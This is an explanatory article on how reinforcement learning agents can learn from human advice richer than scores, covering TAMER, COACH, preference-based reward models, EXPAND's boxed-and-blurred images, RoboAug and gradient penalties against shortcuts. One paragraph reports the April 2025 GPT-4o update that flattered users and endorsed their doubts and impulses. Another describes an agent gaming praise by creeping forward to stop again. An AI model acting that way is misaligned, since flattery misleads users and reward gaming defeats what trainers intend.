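# Learning from human advice beyond numeric labels: visual explanations, concepts and symbolic knowledge in reinforcement learning

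## What does a learner miss when people can give it only a score?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions to take. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it adjusts its behaviour to maximise the total reward over time. A designer normally writes the formula that calculates the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. A simple formula for such a task often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

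People can judge an agent while it learns by pressing a button for "good" or "bad", or by watching two short clips and picking the better one. Either way, the agent ends up with a number. The person usually knows much more, such as which object the agent overlooked or which rule it broke. Research on learning from human advice looks for ways to use that knowledge.

### A car at a stop sign

Suppose an automated car, the agent, is approaching a stop sign at a junction. Its state is the information available to it at that moment, such as the camera image and its speed. It can take one of three actions: stop at the line, brake late and slide over the line, or drive through. The agent's policy gives each action a probability in each state. After the action, the agent enters a new state and receives a reward, perhaps a few points for clearing the junction legally or a heavy penalty for running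 the sign.

Braking earns no immediate reward and slows the agent down. Its benefit comes later, so the agent needs to estimate future reward. The Q-value of an action in a given state is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and acts well afterwards. Most algorithms discount distant rewards, so a point now counts for more than a point in an hour. Suppose the Q-values are 8 for stopping at the line, −2 for braking late and −20 for driving through. An agent that knew these three numbers would need no further instruction at this junction.

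Two more quantities follow from the Q-values. The value of the state, V, is the average Q-value over the actions the current policy takes, and the advantage of an action, A, is how far its Q-value lies above or below that average:

V(s) = Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a), summed over the actions a

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks action a in state s. The advantage therefore depends on how the car currently drives. If it always drives through, V is −20 and braking late has an advantage of +18. Once it always stops at the line, V is 8 and the advantage of braking late falls to −10.

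### "Good" and "bad"

Evaluative feedback is a person's "good" or "bad" judgement of one action in one state. Treating this feedback as a reward often goes wrong, because an agent that adds up praise will look for ways to collect more of it. A car that earns a "good" for every stop could learn to creep forward and stop again. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, avoided this problem with a method called TAMER. They argued that an attentive trainer has already considered the action's future consequences. A passenger who approves of the braking is thinking of the junction ahead, so the agent doesn't need to add up future feedback.

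A TAMER agent fits a model, Ĥ(s,a), that predicts the trainer's judgement of each action, and then takes the action with the highest prediction. At each step, if feedback has arrived, the agent compares it with the prediction and shifts the model by a fraction of the error. Without feedback, it leaves the model unchanged, since the trainer may have stopped watching. When actions come too fast for a person to judge one by one, the algorithm spreads the credit over recent steps according to how long people take to react, and gives none to anything that happened less than 0.2 seconds before the feedback.

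Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. The best comparable learner Knox and Stone could find needed 120 games to reach 50. Methods that search directly for a good policy learned nothing in their first 500 games but eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines. In Mountain Car, a task in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, agents trained by nineteen people outperformed a well-tuned conventional learner for five episodes, then roughly matched it. Human judgement helped the agents learn quickly at first, but Knox and Stone expected the limit on their performance to depend on the information the teacher supplied.

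TAMER assumes that a person's judgment of an action does not depend on how the agent has been behaving. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested this assumption with a virtual dog that had to reach a goal without crossing certain cells. Three groups of participants watched the dog perform badly, passably or well for two episodes. In the third episode, every group saw the dog take the same passable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the same first step at 9.8 on average if the dog had previously performed badly, −18.3 if it had performed passably and −10.8 if it had performed well.

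This is how the advantage behaves in the late-braking example, and MacGlashan and colleagues built their algorithm, COACH, on the resemblance. COACH puts the person's feedback f where a standard algorithm would put its estimate of the advantage:

change in θ = α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ denotes the policy's adjustable numbers and α the step size. The gradient term points in the direction that makes action a more likely, so a positive f pushes the policy towards that action and a negative f pushes it away. On a small wheeled robot, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. TAMER learned the three simple ones but failed on the two that combined earlier lessons. TAMER also unlearned staying still. After a burst of strong praise for it, one later, weaker "good" lowered the prediction until the robot drove off. The comparison somewhat favours COACH, since the trainer was one of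 its inventors and used teaching strategies that COACH is designed to exploit.

*Policy Shaping* (2013) uses a third reading, treating each judgement as direct evidence about whether the action is right, whatever the agent currently does. The choice of reading affects what the car learns. If the passenger says "good" to late braking and means "better than last time", an algorithm that takes it to mean "this is the correct action" will learn to slide over the line.

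### Picking the better clip

A preference label, a person's choice of the better of two behaviours, removes some of the trouble with absolute scores. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of clips one or two seconds long and fitted a reward model to the answers, that is, a network that assigns a reward to each moment. The link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalised in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the summed rewards of the two clips, then

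P(person prefers clip 1) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people made as probable as possible, and the agent then learns from the predicted reward by ordinary reinforcement learning. With 700 comparisons per task, each taking three to five seconds, people could teach simulated robots most of a standard set of skills. Teaching a backflip, for which no one had a reward formula, took about an hour of a person's time. Developers of language models now use the same probability formula to learn rewards from choices between two responses.

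It recovers only the differences between scores, though, so adding ten points to every clip changes no prediction. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, point out that no set of scores can reproduce circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A single choice also doesn't show precisely how strong a preference is, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes, so comparisons can favour an option whose expected reward is lower. For example, a driving style that passengers find slightly smoother on nine trips and terrifying on the tenth wins nine comparisons out of ten.

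### What the passenger knew

When a car drives through a junction and the passenger presses "bad", the camera image may contain ten objects, including a stop sign, a cyclist, a parked van and a shop's red awning. The passenger knows that the sign and the cyclist mattered, but the agent receives only a score of −1. It can fit its predictions to that score by associating the danger with the awning, and nothing will correct the mistake as long as it trains on the same street. More labels can eventually fix this if the car encounters junctions without awnings and awnings without junctions, and someone is there to judge each case.

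Guan, Verma and colleagues (2021), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a car at a stop sign to show what a score leaves out. The example motivates EXPAND, a method that trains on marked regions of an image. They add that giving this extra information doesn't have to take extra expertise, since a passenger who doesn't know the correct steering angle can still point at the sign.

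Preference labels have the same gap. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), if most of the preferred answers in a dataset are detailed or polite, a Bradley–Terry reward model may raise the value of detail and politeness everywhere, including where they are irrelevant. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that such feedback can favour agreeable responses, but it blamed several changes in combination, so the case doesn't isolate the ratings as the cause. Still, a thumbs-up for a correct answer and a thumbs-up for a pleasing one are recorded as the same number, so the two can't be separated by adding up the ratings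 more carefully.

When people can choose their own words, they often say more than "good" or "bad". *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (2020) put 104 pairs of people into a teaching game in which the teacher could write anything. Teachers gave evaluations in 63% of episodes, descriptions of what was desirable in 34%, and direct commands in only 6%. They tended to describe first, to correct specific behaviour, and to move on to evaluation as the learner's score improved. A plain score therefore seems to suit a learner who is already nearly right. Knox and Stone observed that trainers sometimes know that an agent did badly but cannot work out why. A score also suits these trainers, because advice is harder for them to give.

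### Counting the bits

Information theory puts a rough ceiling on how much information each message can carry. Picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log₂ N bits, so a "good" or "bad" carries at most 1 bit. A predictable answer carries less. If the agent already predicts "bad" with 90% probability, the answer carries about 0.47 bits on average. Human error also lowers the ceiling. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which makes 5% of answers wrong and reduces the maximum to about 0.71 bits.

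The passenger could also name the two objects out of ten that mattered. There are 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 possible pairs, so naming a pair provides at most log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits. The verdict and the pair together provide at most 6.5 bits, compared with 1 for the verdict alone.

This does not mean the agent learns six times faster. The 5.5-bit figure holds only if all 45 pairs were equally likely beforehand. If the agent already gave one pair a 90% probability and spread the rest evenly, naming the correct pair would add about 1 bit on average. Guan and colleagues also observe that the relevant objects are usually the same in neighbouring frames, so marking the sign again half a second later adds almost nothing. An algorithm still has to use the information about which objects matter to work out what to do, and it may do so badly. The count also leaves out the person's time. If marking objects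 gives six times the bits but takes ten times as long as giving a score, the agent gets less information per minute of the person's time.

A low bit count doesn't reliably predict failure either. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that a language model learning from right-or-wrong rewards absorbs about 1 bit per attempt. In one of the company's experiments, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 mathematics problems provided at most 320,000 bits. Training a small add-on with 3 million parameters on these attempts worked as well as training the full model's 8 billion. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that training on one number at the end of a very long text works far better than this arithmetic suggests. A few of the right bits can greatly improve a model that already has most of the knowledge it needs. The bit count shows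 that one piece of advice could replace several labels, but only experiments can show whether it does.

### From advice to a learning signal

The passenger could tell the car more in several ways. She could draw a box around the stop sign. This is a visual explanation, which marks the image regions or objects that matter for the decision. She could use a concept, a property with a name people understand, and tell the car that "pedestrian waiting" was true at that moment. Or she could supply symbolic knowledge, such as the rule that a car must stop completely before the line and may enter the junction only when it is clear. Concepts and rules both require a vocabulary that the person and the agent share.

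Researchers have wanted programs that can take advice since almost the beginning of AI. In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy (1959) proposed an "advice taker", a program that users could improve "merely by making statements to it". They would need no more knowledge of its workings than they would need to instruct a human. The program would store each statement as a premise in formal logic and deduce what to do.

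A neural network learns from quantities such as rewards, errors and examples, so people can't simply add advice to it as a sentence. Someone has to decide which of these quantities the advice will become. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) distinguishes four stages at which advice can enter: the reward, the value function, the policy and the final decision. Marks on images and descriptions of tasks call for a somewhat different division, because they can also affect what the agent perceives, which examples it trains on and the order in which it works through a task.

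| Where advice enters | What it changes | The stop sign as an example |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The number the agent receives after a step | A bonus for standing still at the line |
| Value or policy target | The Q-value or action probability that training aims at | "Stop" must have the highest Q-value in this state |
| Internal representation | The features the network computes from its input | The network must detect "stop sign present" on the way to its decision |
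| Training data | The examples the agent learns from | Copies of the image with different shop fronts and the same verdict |
| Subgoals | The intermediate aims the agent pursues | First come to a standstill at the line, then cross |
| Allowed actions | The choices open to the agent | No "drive through" until the car has stopped |

The numeric methods fit the same scheme. Preference labels act on the reward, COACH acts on the policy target, and TAMER acts on something close to a value target, since its model scores each action and the agent takes the highest-scoring one.

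The same advice can have different effects depending on where it enters the learning process. If "stop at stop signs" is a bonus in the reward, the car weighs it against other rewards and may still run the sign if it gains enough by arriving early. A reward machine, a small state machine that tracks progress through a task, can limit the bonus to one per junction, which would remove the incentive to creep forward for more. If the advice is instead a limit on the car's actions, the car always stops when it detects a sign. But because it never drives through without stopping, it can't find out whether the rule was wrong, for instance when the "sign" is a picture on the back of a lorry.

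People can also give an agent subgoals. The Gradient's *How to Train your Decision-Making AIs* describes a person setting subgoals in a video game, such as reaching the foot of a ladder, while the agent learns the individual moves by trial and error. Trial and error is harmless in a game, but on a physical robot it is hazardous, according to the article, and people often have to demonstrate the low-level movements as well.

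## How does marking part of an image become a training signal?

A box around a stop sign is four numbers, two for the position of its top left corner and two for its width and height. It isn't obvious how a network that learns from rewards could use them. EXPAND, a method Guan and colleagues published in 2021, turns the box into extra training examples. It copies the image, blurs everything outside the box, and trains the agent to judge its actions the same way in both images.

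Before EXPAND, researchers had used marked images to train image classifiers, and recordings of people's gaze to train agents that imitate people. Guan and colleagues presented EXPAND as the first study to use visual explanations from a trainer who watches and judges a reinforcement learner. Robot-learning methods from 2026 develop this idea further, but they have many more parts, so it is easier to see in EXPAND how drawing a box on an image changes the agent's behaviour.

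### Collecting labels and boxes

EXPAND builds on a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that takes a game screen as input and outputs a Q-value for each action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, sometimes tries a random one, and stores each move and its reward in memory. Every few episodes, the program replays some recent play to the trainer, who labels actions "good" or "bad" and draws boxes around whatever mattered for the decision.

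The agent stores these answers in a separate memory, so it can learn from the same one many times. At each training step, it updates its network twice, first on 64 stored moves with their game rewards and then on 64 stored answers from the trainer.

The replay window works like a video player. The trainer presses A for "good", S for "bad" or D for no opinion, and drags the mouse to draw a box. Drawing on every frame would take too long, so an object tracker carries each box over to neighbouring frames. In the racing game Enduro, the program automatically outlines all the lanes and cars, and the trainer only has to deselect the irrelevant ones. Guan and colleagues describe this in their slides as communication at the level of objects, even though the agent works with pixels. Deselecting is quick as long as the detector recognises the relevant object, so a trainer who wanted to point out a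 patch of ice would have to draw it by hand.

### The loss for a label

Training adjusts the agent to reduce a number called the loss. EXPAND calculates a loss for each label by comparing the trainer's judgement with the agent's ranking of its actions. Suppose the Q-values in a driving game are 2.0 for steering left, 1.8 for braking and 1.5 for steering right, so the agent prefers to steer left.

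If the policy always takes the top-ranked action, the value of the state, from which advantages are measured, is simply the highest Q-value, 2.0. Left then has an advantage of 0, braking −0.2 and right −0.5, and no action can have an advantage above zero. EXPAND takes "good" to mean that the action belongs at the top, so its loss is the distance to the top:

L_good = Q(s, top action) − Q(s,a)

"Bad" means that the action does not belong at the top. If the agent already ranks another action higher, the loss is zero. Otherwise it is

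L_bad = Q(s,a) − (highest Q-value among the other actions − l)

where l is a margin, which Guan and colleagues set to 0.05. The example gives these results:

| Label | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Good" on brake | 2.0 − 1.8 | 0.2 |
| "Good" on left | 2.0 − 2.0 | 0 |
| "Bad" on left | 2.0 − (1.8 − 0.05) | 0.25 |
| "Bad" on brake | Brake already ranks below left | 0 |

Training on "bad" for left lowers the Q-value of left relative to braking and stops as soon as left ranks below braking. The margin keeps the loss at 0.05 when the two are almost level. Without it, the loss would shrink to zero at a tie, and the agent might keep steering left. The loss for "good" has no margin, so training on it can stop at a tie. A "bad" label doesn't specify a better action, so even if the trainer thought right was the correct choice, the agent will switch to braking, its own second choice, and the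 trainer will have to correct it again.

EXPAND applies the trainer's labels directly to the Q-values, so unlike TAMER it needs no separate model of the trainer's judgements. It also treats a label as independent of how the agent has been behaving, which COACH does not. Guan and colleagues chose this interpretation because a DQN learns from stored experience. If a trainer used "good" to mean "better than your recent driving", the label would go out of date as the driving improved, but the agent would keep learning from it. EXPAND therefore uses the label incorrectly when a trainer does mean "better than last time".

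### Blurring everything outside the boxes

So far the agent has used only the labels. To use the boxes, the program builds a mask M, which is 1 for each pixel inside a box and 0 for each pixel outside. If x is the image and G(x) is a blurred version of it, the altered copy is

φ(x) = M ⊙ x + (1 − M) ⊙ G(x)

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. Inside the boxes the copy keeps the original pixels, and outside them it takes the blurred ones. The equation in the paper has M and 1 − M the other way round, which would blur the stop sign and leave the shop's awning sharp. The paper's text and its example picture show that this is a misprint.

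The agent's input is a stack of four greyscale frames, each 84 by 84 pixels, and the program blurs each frame using that frame's mask. It makes five blurred copies of every state the trainer has judged, varying the filter width (5 or 11 pixels) and the strength of the blur. Guan and colleagues tried one, five and twelve copies in two of their games and found that the extra copies helped only slightly.

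Other programs also alter training images, for instance by shifting them a few pixels, while keeping their labels. This is called data augmentation. The changes have to be small when the program has no information about which parts of an image matter, because a larger change could erase the one object that decides the action. Guan and colleagues distinguish between content, the information that determines the right decision, and style, which is everything else. Augmentation should vary the style and leave the content alone. The trainer's boxes mark the content, so the program can alter the rest much more heavily. Guan and colleagues call this context-aware data augmentation.

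They chose blurring because it doesn't add anything to the picture. Painting the background black would also hide it, but in one of their games the destination is a black square, and the agent could mistake a painted patch for it. Blurring is less effective at hiding large areas, though. An 11-pixel filter smears a small dot, but a dark area 30 pixels wide stays dark in the middle. If the agent had linked danger to the awning and the awning took up a third of the frame, blurring it would do little to break the link.

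EXPAND assumes that the trainer's verdict still holds when the background is blurred, so it calculates the label's loss on the copies as well as on the original. It also compares the Q-values themselves, through an invariance loss:

L_I = average of |Q(s,a) − Q(φ(s),a)| over all copies and all actions

Suppose the trainer has labelled braking "good", and the Q-values in one blurred copy are 1.2 for left, 1.9 for braking and 1.4 for right. Braking already ranks first, so the label adds no loss on this copy. But the Q-value of left has dropped by 0.8 although only the background changed, so the agent's preference for left depended on the background. The three Q-values changed by 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, an average of 0.33. The invariance loss therefore detects a dependence on the background that the label alone would miss in this copy.

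The total feedback loss is

L_F = 1.0 · L_A + 0.1 · L_I

where L_A is the loss from the labels. In the example, the label contributes 0.2 from the original image and the invariance loss contributes 0.033. Guan and colleagues fixed the first weight at 1.0 without trying other values and took 0.1 from earlier work on ordinary augmentation. A small weight also guards against a degenerate solution, which they described in an earlier version of the paper. A network that gives every action in every state the same Q-value has an invariance loss of zero, and it is useless as a player.

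### Five games with simulated trainers

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a game of their own, Pixel-Taxi, and on four Atari games. In Pixel-Taxi, the agent moves a grey square around a grid, must pick up the right passenger from several coloured dots, and earns a reward only for delivering that passenger to the destination. The passengers start in new places every time, so the agent can't memorise a route. The Atari games were Pong, Asterix, Enduro and the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must make a long series of correct moves before it receives any reward.

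Guan and colleagues ran each method five times from different random starting points, with simulated trainers giving all the feedback. They wrote rules for each game to decide which objects to box. In Pong, the program marked the ball and both paddles. In Enduro, it marked the lanes, the player's car and the cars ahead. In Montezuma's Revenge, the marked objects depended on the agent's position. Simulated trainers don't get tired or draw boxes carelessly, and their rules already describe well what matters in the game, so the results show what EXPAND can do with nearly ideal advice.

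The two main baselines were DQN-TAMER, a deep-learning descendant of TAMER that learns from both game rewards and labels, and DQN-Feedback, which is EXPAND without the boxes. Only the comparison with DQN-Feedback therefore isolates what the visual explanations add.

In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, EXPAND needed about 35% fewer samples to learn to play well. According to the slides by Guan and colleagues, the reduction was the same for game steps and labels. In Enduro, EXPAND needed over 30% fewer game steps than DQN-TAMER, about 80,000 compared with 120,000. DQN-TAMER also handles the labels differently, so this difference combines the effects of the boxes and the new loss.

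In the earlier version of the paper, EXPAND agents with human trainers solved the first room of Montezuma's Revenge an average of 15 times within 100,000 game steps, twice as often as DQN-TAMER agents. In the final experiments, EXPAND did no better there than DQN-Feedback, so its advantage over DQN-TAMER probably came from how it uses labels, not from the boxes. The boxes may not have helped because the agent's main difficulty in this room is finding the right sequence of moves, and a box around the key doesn't show how to reach it.

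### Other ways to use the same boxes

The boxes could have entered training in other ways, two of which Guan and colleagues adapted from earlier work. One of them, Ex-AGIL, trains an extra network to predict which pixels a person would mark, then masks the image with this prediction before the agent chooses an action. *Uni-RLHF* (2024), which presents a platform for collecting human feedback, describes a similar approach in which a predictor turns boxes into a saliency map. The agent receives this map either as an additional image channel or multiplied with the original image.

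Attention-Align, the other alternative, computes a saliency map from the agent's own network instead of using a separate predictor. It then adds a loss for each pixel where the map differs from the person's boxes. This is meant to teach the agent to choose the right action while attending to the right place.

EXPAND outperformed both, although all three methods had the same information. Attention-Align didn't produce a usable policy in any of the five tasks.

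Part of the reason is how the methods work. Ex-AGIL depends on its predictor whenever the agent acts. If the predictor misses the ball in Pong, the mask removes the ball from the policy's input. The predictor is at its worst early in training, when it has been trained on few boxes. EXPAND uses the boxes only during training, and afterwards the agent acts on the full, sharp image. Attention-Align corrects a map of the network's attention, while EXPAND corrects the Q-values that determine the action. EXPAND's loss rises if the Q-values change when only the background changes, regardless of the attention map.

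Guan and colleagues suggest that Attention-Align failed so completely because attention losses from image classification don't suit a learner as unstable as deep reinforcement learning, and that augmentation is a more stable way to influence it. An image classifier trains on fixed answers, whereas a DQN trains on estimates of future reward that it calculates itself. Its targets therefore move while it learns, and adding an attention loss could disrupt that learning. This explanation is a conjecture, because the experiments didn't vary how stable the learner was. They show that one way of computing attention maps, with one weight for the loss, didn't work in five games, but a different map or weight might have done better.

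Guan and colleagues compared EXPAND with ordinary augmentation, which ignores the boxes. One version shifted each frame by up to four pixels, and another blurred the whole frame, including the objects the agent needed to see. Neither matched EXPAND, so more varied training images alone can't explain its gains.

An ablation, which removes parts of a method one at a time, tested the two uses of the blurred copies. In Pixel-Taxi and Pong, agents did clearly better than with plain labels when they only reused the label on the copies, and also when they only kept their Q-values constant across the copies. They learned fastest when they did both.

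The robotics study *PICA-WAM* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, October 2026) helps explain why the two work better together. It used models that predict both a video of what will happen next and the robot's movements. The method alters the appearance of the whole image, and nobody marks any part of it. Zou, Yao and colleagues point out that augmentation treats the original and altered images as separate examples and scores the answer to each. Training never compares the images, so the network can answer both correctly while representing them quite differently. Their added loss makes the representation of the altered image match that of the original.

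On five kinds of visual disturbance in a simulated robot benchmark, the success rate was 69.6% without augmentation, 79.0% with it, and 83.1% with the added loss. Comparing different appearances accounts for 1.8 points of the final 4.1-point gain, since a version that matched representations without any difference in appearance between them reached 81.3%. Zou and colleagues also measured how far the robot's hand strayed when the picture changed in a way that training hadn't covered. The average deviation fell from 16.4 millimetres to 11.2 with augmentation and to 6.2 with the added loss.

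### Half an hour with a human trainer

Boxes are useful only if people can supply them quickly. In a small study on Enduro, Guan and colleagues had people train agents in three runs of at most 30 minutes. The trainers gave 2,026 labels when they also gave visual explanations and 2,405 when they gave only labels. Drawing and deselecting boxes therefore reduced the number of labels by about 16%.

That is little human effort, but 2,026 labels in 30 minutes is more than one per second, which is faster than anyone can draw boxes. The tracker produced many of them. In the earlier version of the paper, the program also applied each judgement to all the frames shown between 2 and 0.2 seconds before it, so a single judgement produced many labels. Neighbouring labels must often have been nearly identical.

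If the 35% reduction in labels from Pixel-Taxi and Pong also held for people working at this pace, a trainer would need about 23% less time than with plain labels. This estimate is rough because it combines a result from simulated trainers with the speed of human trainers in another game. The human trainers were three graduate students, too few to show how quickly or accurately most people would mark images.

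The total amount of feedback is a bigger obstacle. In the earlier version's experiments with simulated trainers, EXPAND needed about 30,000 explained labels in Pixel-Taxi and 35,000 in Pong, while DQN-TAMER needed more than 50,000 in each. Pixel-Taxi is a simple game in which a square has to fetch a dot, but at the pace of the Enduro study, 30,000 labels would take a person more than seven hours. The same version has some evidence that agents can learn from less feedback. With human trainers, about 10,000 labels and roughly an hour of interaction, EXPAND scored over 30% higher than DQN-TAMER in both Enduro and Asterix.

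### One marked image per task

Later methods need far less marking by people because general-purpose vision models can now do most of it. In *RoboAug* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a person draws boxes on one image per task. A detector and an image-matching model find the same objects at the start of every other recording, and a tracker follows them through the remaining frames. The robot learns by imitating recorded human demonstrations, without rewards or "good" and "bad" labels.

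RoboAug cuts out the marked objects and the robot's arm and puts them on an entirely new background from an image generator:

new image = M ⊙ original + (1 − M) ⊙ generated background

This is EXPAND's corrected formula with a different picture in place of the blur. The new background also removes the large dark awning, which a blur would leave visible. Wang and colleagues added 250 such recordings to 50 real ones for each task, then tested the robots with unfamiliar backgrounds, lighting and clutter all at once. One robot arm succeeded in 47% of attempts, compared with 31% with the best competing augmentation method and 9% without augmentation. Two other robots succeeded in 60% and 67% of attempts, compared with 34% and 42% with the best competing method.

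Like EXPAND, RoboAug uses an added loss as well as altered images. The loss trains the network to represent the same marked object similarly wherever it appears, and differently from other marked objects. On two tasks, the success rate was 55% with the new backgrounds alone, 33% with the added loss alone, and 68% with both. Perfect masks raised this to 75%, so errors in finding the objects had lowered the success rate by seven points. According to Wang and colleagues, a robot trained with bad masks in methods of this type can learn to grasp at empty space.

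Even with a perfect mask, the agent can't tell which features inside the marked region matter. A box around a stop sign contains its shape, colour, lettering and perhaps a sticker. *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning* (2026), on robots for farm work, addresses this by altering the marked region too. The method overlays complex random textures outside the region. Inside it, the designers must use their knowledge of each task to choose changes that don't affect the correct action.

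## Does guiding a model's attention make it learn the right thing?

EXPAND and RoboAug alter the images that an agent trains on. Another approach leaves the images unaltered and uses a person's marks to raise the network's loss whenever its output depends on the wrong part of an image. The idea comes from supervised learning, where a model trains on examples with known answers, and researchers have since applied it to robots and simulated cars. Most of these methods improve performance, but it is harder to show that the improvement comes from the model relying on what people marked.

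### Penalising the wrong reasons

Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water in photographs, so a model can learn to classify birds by background and then misclassify a landbird above a lake. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls the link between background and label a spurious correlation, and a model that relies on it has learned a shortcut. Models often learn the shortcut because it is simpler or less noisy than the features people want them to use.

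Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, discouraged shortcuts by penalising input gradients. An input gradient measures how much the model's output changes when one pixel becomes slightly brighter. If it is large for a pixel in a shop's awning, the output depends on the awning. A person supplies a mask A, which is 1 for irrelevant pixels and 0 for all others, the reverse of EXPAND's mask. The loss is

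L = − Σ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σ (Aₙd · ∂/∂xₙd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σ θᵢ²

where n counts the images, k the possible answers and d the pixels. The model gives answer k the probability ŷ, and y is 1 for the correct answer. The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises dependence on masked pixels, and the third keeps the network's weights θ small.

Suppose a model choosing between "stop" and "go" gives "stop" a probability of 0.9. With two answers, the gradient in the middle term is (1 − 2 × 0.9) × w, where w is how strongly the awning pixel pushes the model towards "stop". If w is 2, the gradient is −1.6 and its square is 2.56. If training reduces w to 0.5, the square falls to 0.16.

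The loss shrinks the gradients of irrelevant pixels but isn't designed to enlarge those of relevant ones. Nobody knows in advance how large the relevant gradients should be, and they are often rightly small. When a model already detects a stop sign with near-total confidence, making one pixel of the sign brighter should change almost nothing.

Ross and colleagues tested the loss on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. With the squares masked in the loss, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level the network reached on normal digits.

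Developers usually choose weights like λ₁ by checking accuracy on held-out data, but if those data contain the same shortcut, this check favors models that use it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about equally large. A weight ten times too large or too small did little harm, but a far larger one kept the model from learning the correct answers, so it could only guess.

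The loss can work without a mask for every image. In a set of tiny coloured images that two rules could each classify perfectly, the network always learned the rule about the corners when it was trained without masks. Masking the corners in about 1,000 images, 5% of the set, made it learn the other rule. Fifty masked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

### Correcting an explanation

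Drawing a mask in advance requires someone to guess which shortcut the model will learn. In explanatory interactive learning, the user sees an explanation of the model's answer before giving feedback. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020), the model picks an example, gives an answer and highlights the parts of the input that produced it. If the answer is wrong, the user corrects it. If the answer is right but the highlighted parts are irrelevant, the user flags them, and the model trains again. An ordinary label wouldn't help in the second case because it would only confirm the answer the model already gives.

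*Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier system, EluciDebug, that did this with emails. It showed users which words it used to separate work messages from personal ones, and let them adjust the weights of those words. With labels alone, a user could have told the system that a colleague's message about baseball was personal, but not which words to use to recognise the next one.

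Nobody can adjust the weights of a deep network by hand in this way, so Schramowski and colleagues tried two other methods. They used the loss from Ross and colleagues, and separately they added counterexamples, which are copies of an image with the same label but random values in the irrelevant part. EXPAND does something similar with blurring. On pictures of clothing with a telltale square in the corner, test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample per image, and 85% with either three counterexamples per image or the loss. A simulated user supplied these corrections and never missed an irrelevant region, so people would probably do somewhat worse.

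Schramowski and colleagues also trained a network to detect disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy made them suspicious because the task is difficult. The highlighted regions showed that the network was using the gel under the discs. After they corrected the network, its accuracy on ordinary images fell to 95%, so a developer using only this test would have kept the uncorrected version. When they replaced the background with the average colour of the whole image, the uncorrected network dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, while the corrected one scored 82%.

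### The brake light on the dashboard

Much of the work on agents uses imitation learning from recorded demonstrations, as RoboAug does. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, is supervised learning in which the agent learns to predict the expert's action from the camera image. The agent can therefore learn shortcuts, as an image classifier can. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) identified this as a fundamental problem of imitation. Causal confusion means the agent treats something that merely accompanies the expert's action as the reason for it.

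Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, describe a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking perfectly in the recordings, but an agent that learns to brake when the light is on will fail on the road, because the light stays off until the agent brakes. In a similar example from *CIVIL* (2025), a cup always stands beside a bowl during training, so a robot can learn to find the cup by locating the bowl. This works until somebody moves the bowl.

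Reinforcement learning corrects some of these errors because the agent experiences the results of its own actions. If it waits for its own brake light before braking, it runs the stop sign and is penalized. But cues that always appear with the danger on its training route, like the red awning, can still mislead it. Learning the reward from people's choices doesn't remove the problem either. According to *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), researchers found causal confusion in rewards learned from preferences on three robot tasks, even with large numbers of comparisons.

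### Clicking on a few frames

*ViSaRL* is the closest of these methods to EXPAND, because it uses reinforcement learning in simulation. In Liang, Thomason and Bıyık's (2024) version, a person clicks on the relevant parts of a few images, and the program turns each click into a soft-edged region marked as important. A second network, the saliency predictor, learns from these examples to produce a saliency map for any image. The agent receives this map along with the camera image, so it needs the predictor both during training and when acting.

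Liang and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, in which a robot arm reaches for a target or opens a drawer, a door or a tap. They trained each version three times from different random starting points. With a conventional image network, the average success rate rose from 46% to 58%. With a network that had first learned to reconstruct hidden patches of images and saliency maps, it rose from 48% to 65%. Using the maps only in this first stage gave 57%, so about half of the improvement didn't require a map while the robot acted.

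The averages combine tasks with very different gains. With the conventional network, more than half of the total gain came from opening the drawer, where success rose from 18% to 48%. Success with the tap rose only from 82% to 86%. The drawer result of 18% also varied widely between training runs, and three runs are few for that much variation.

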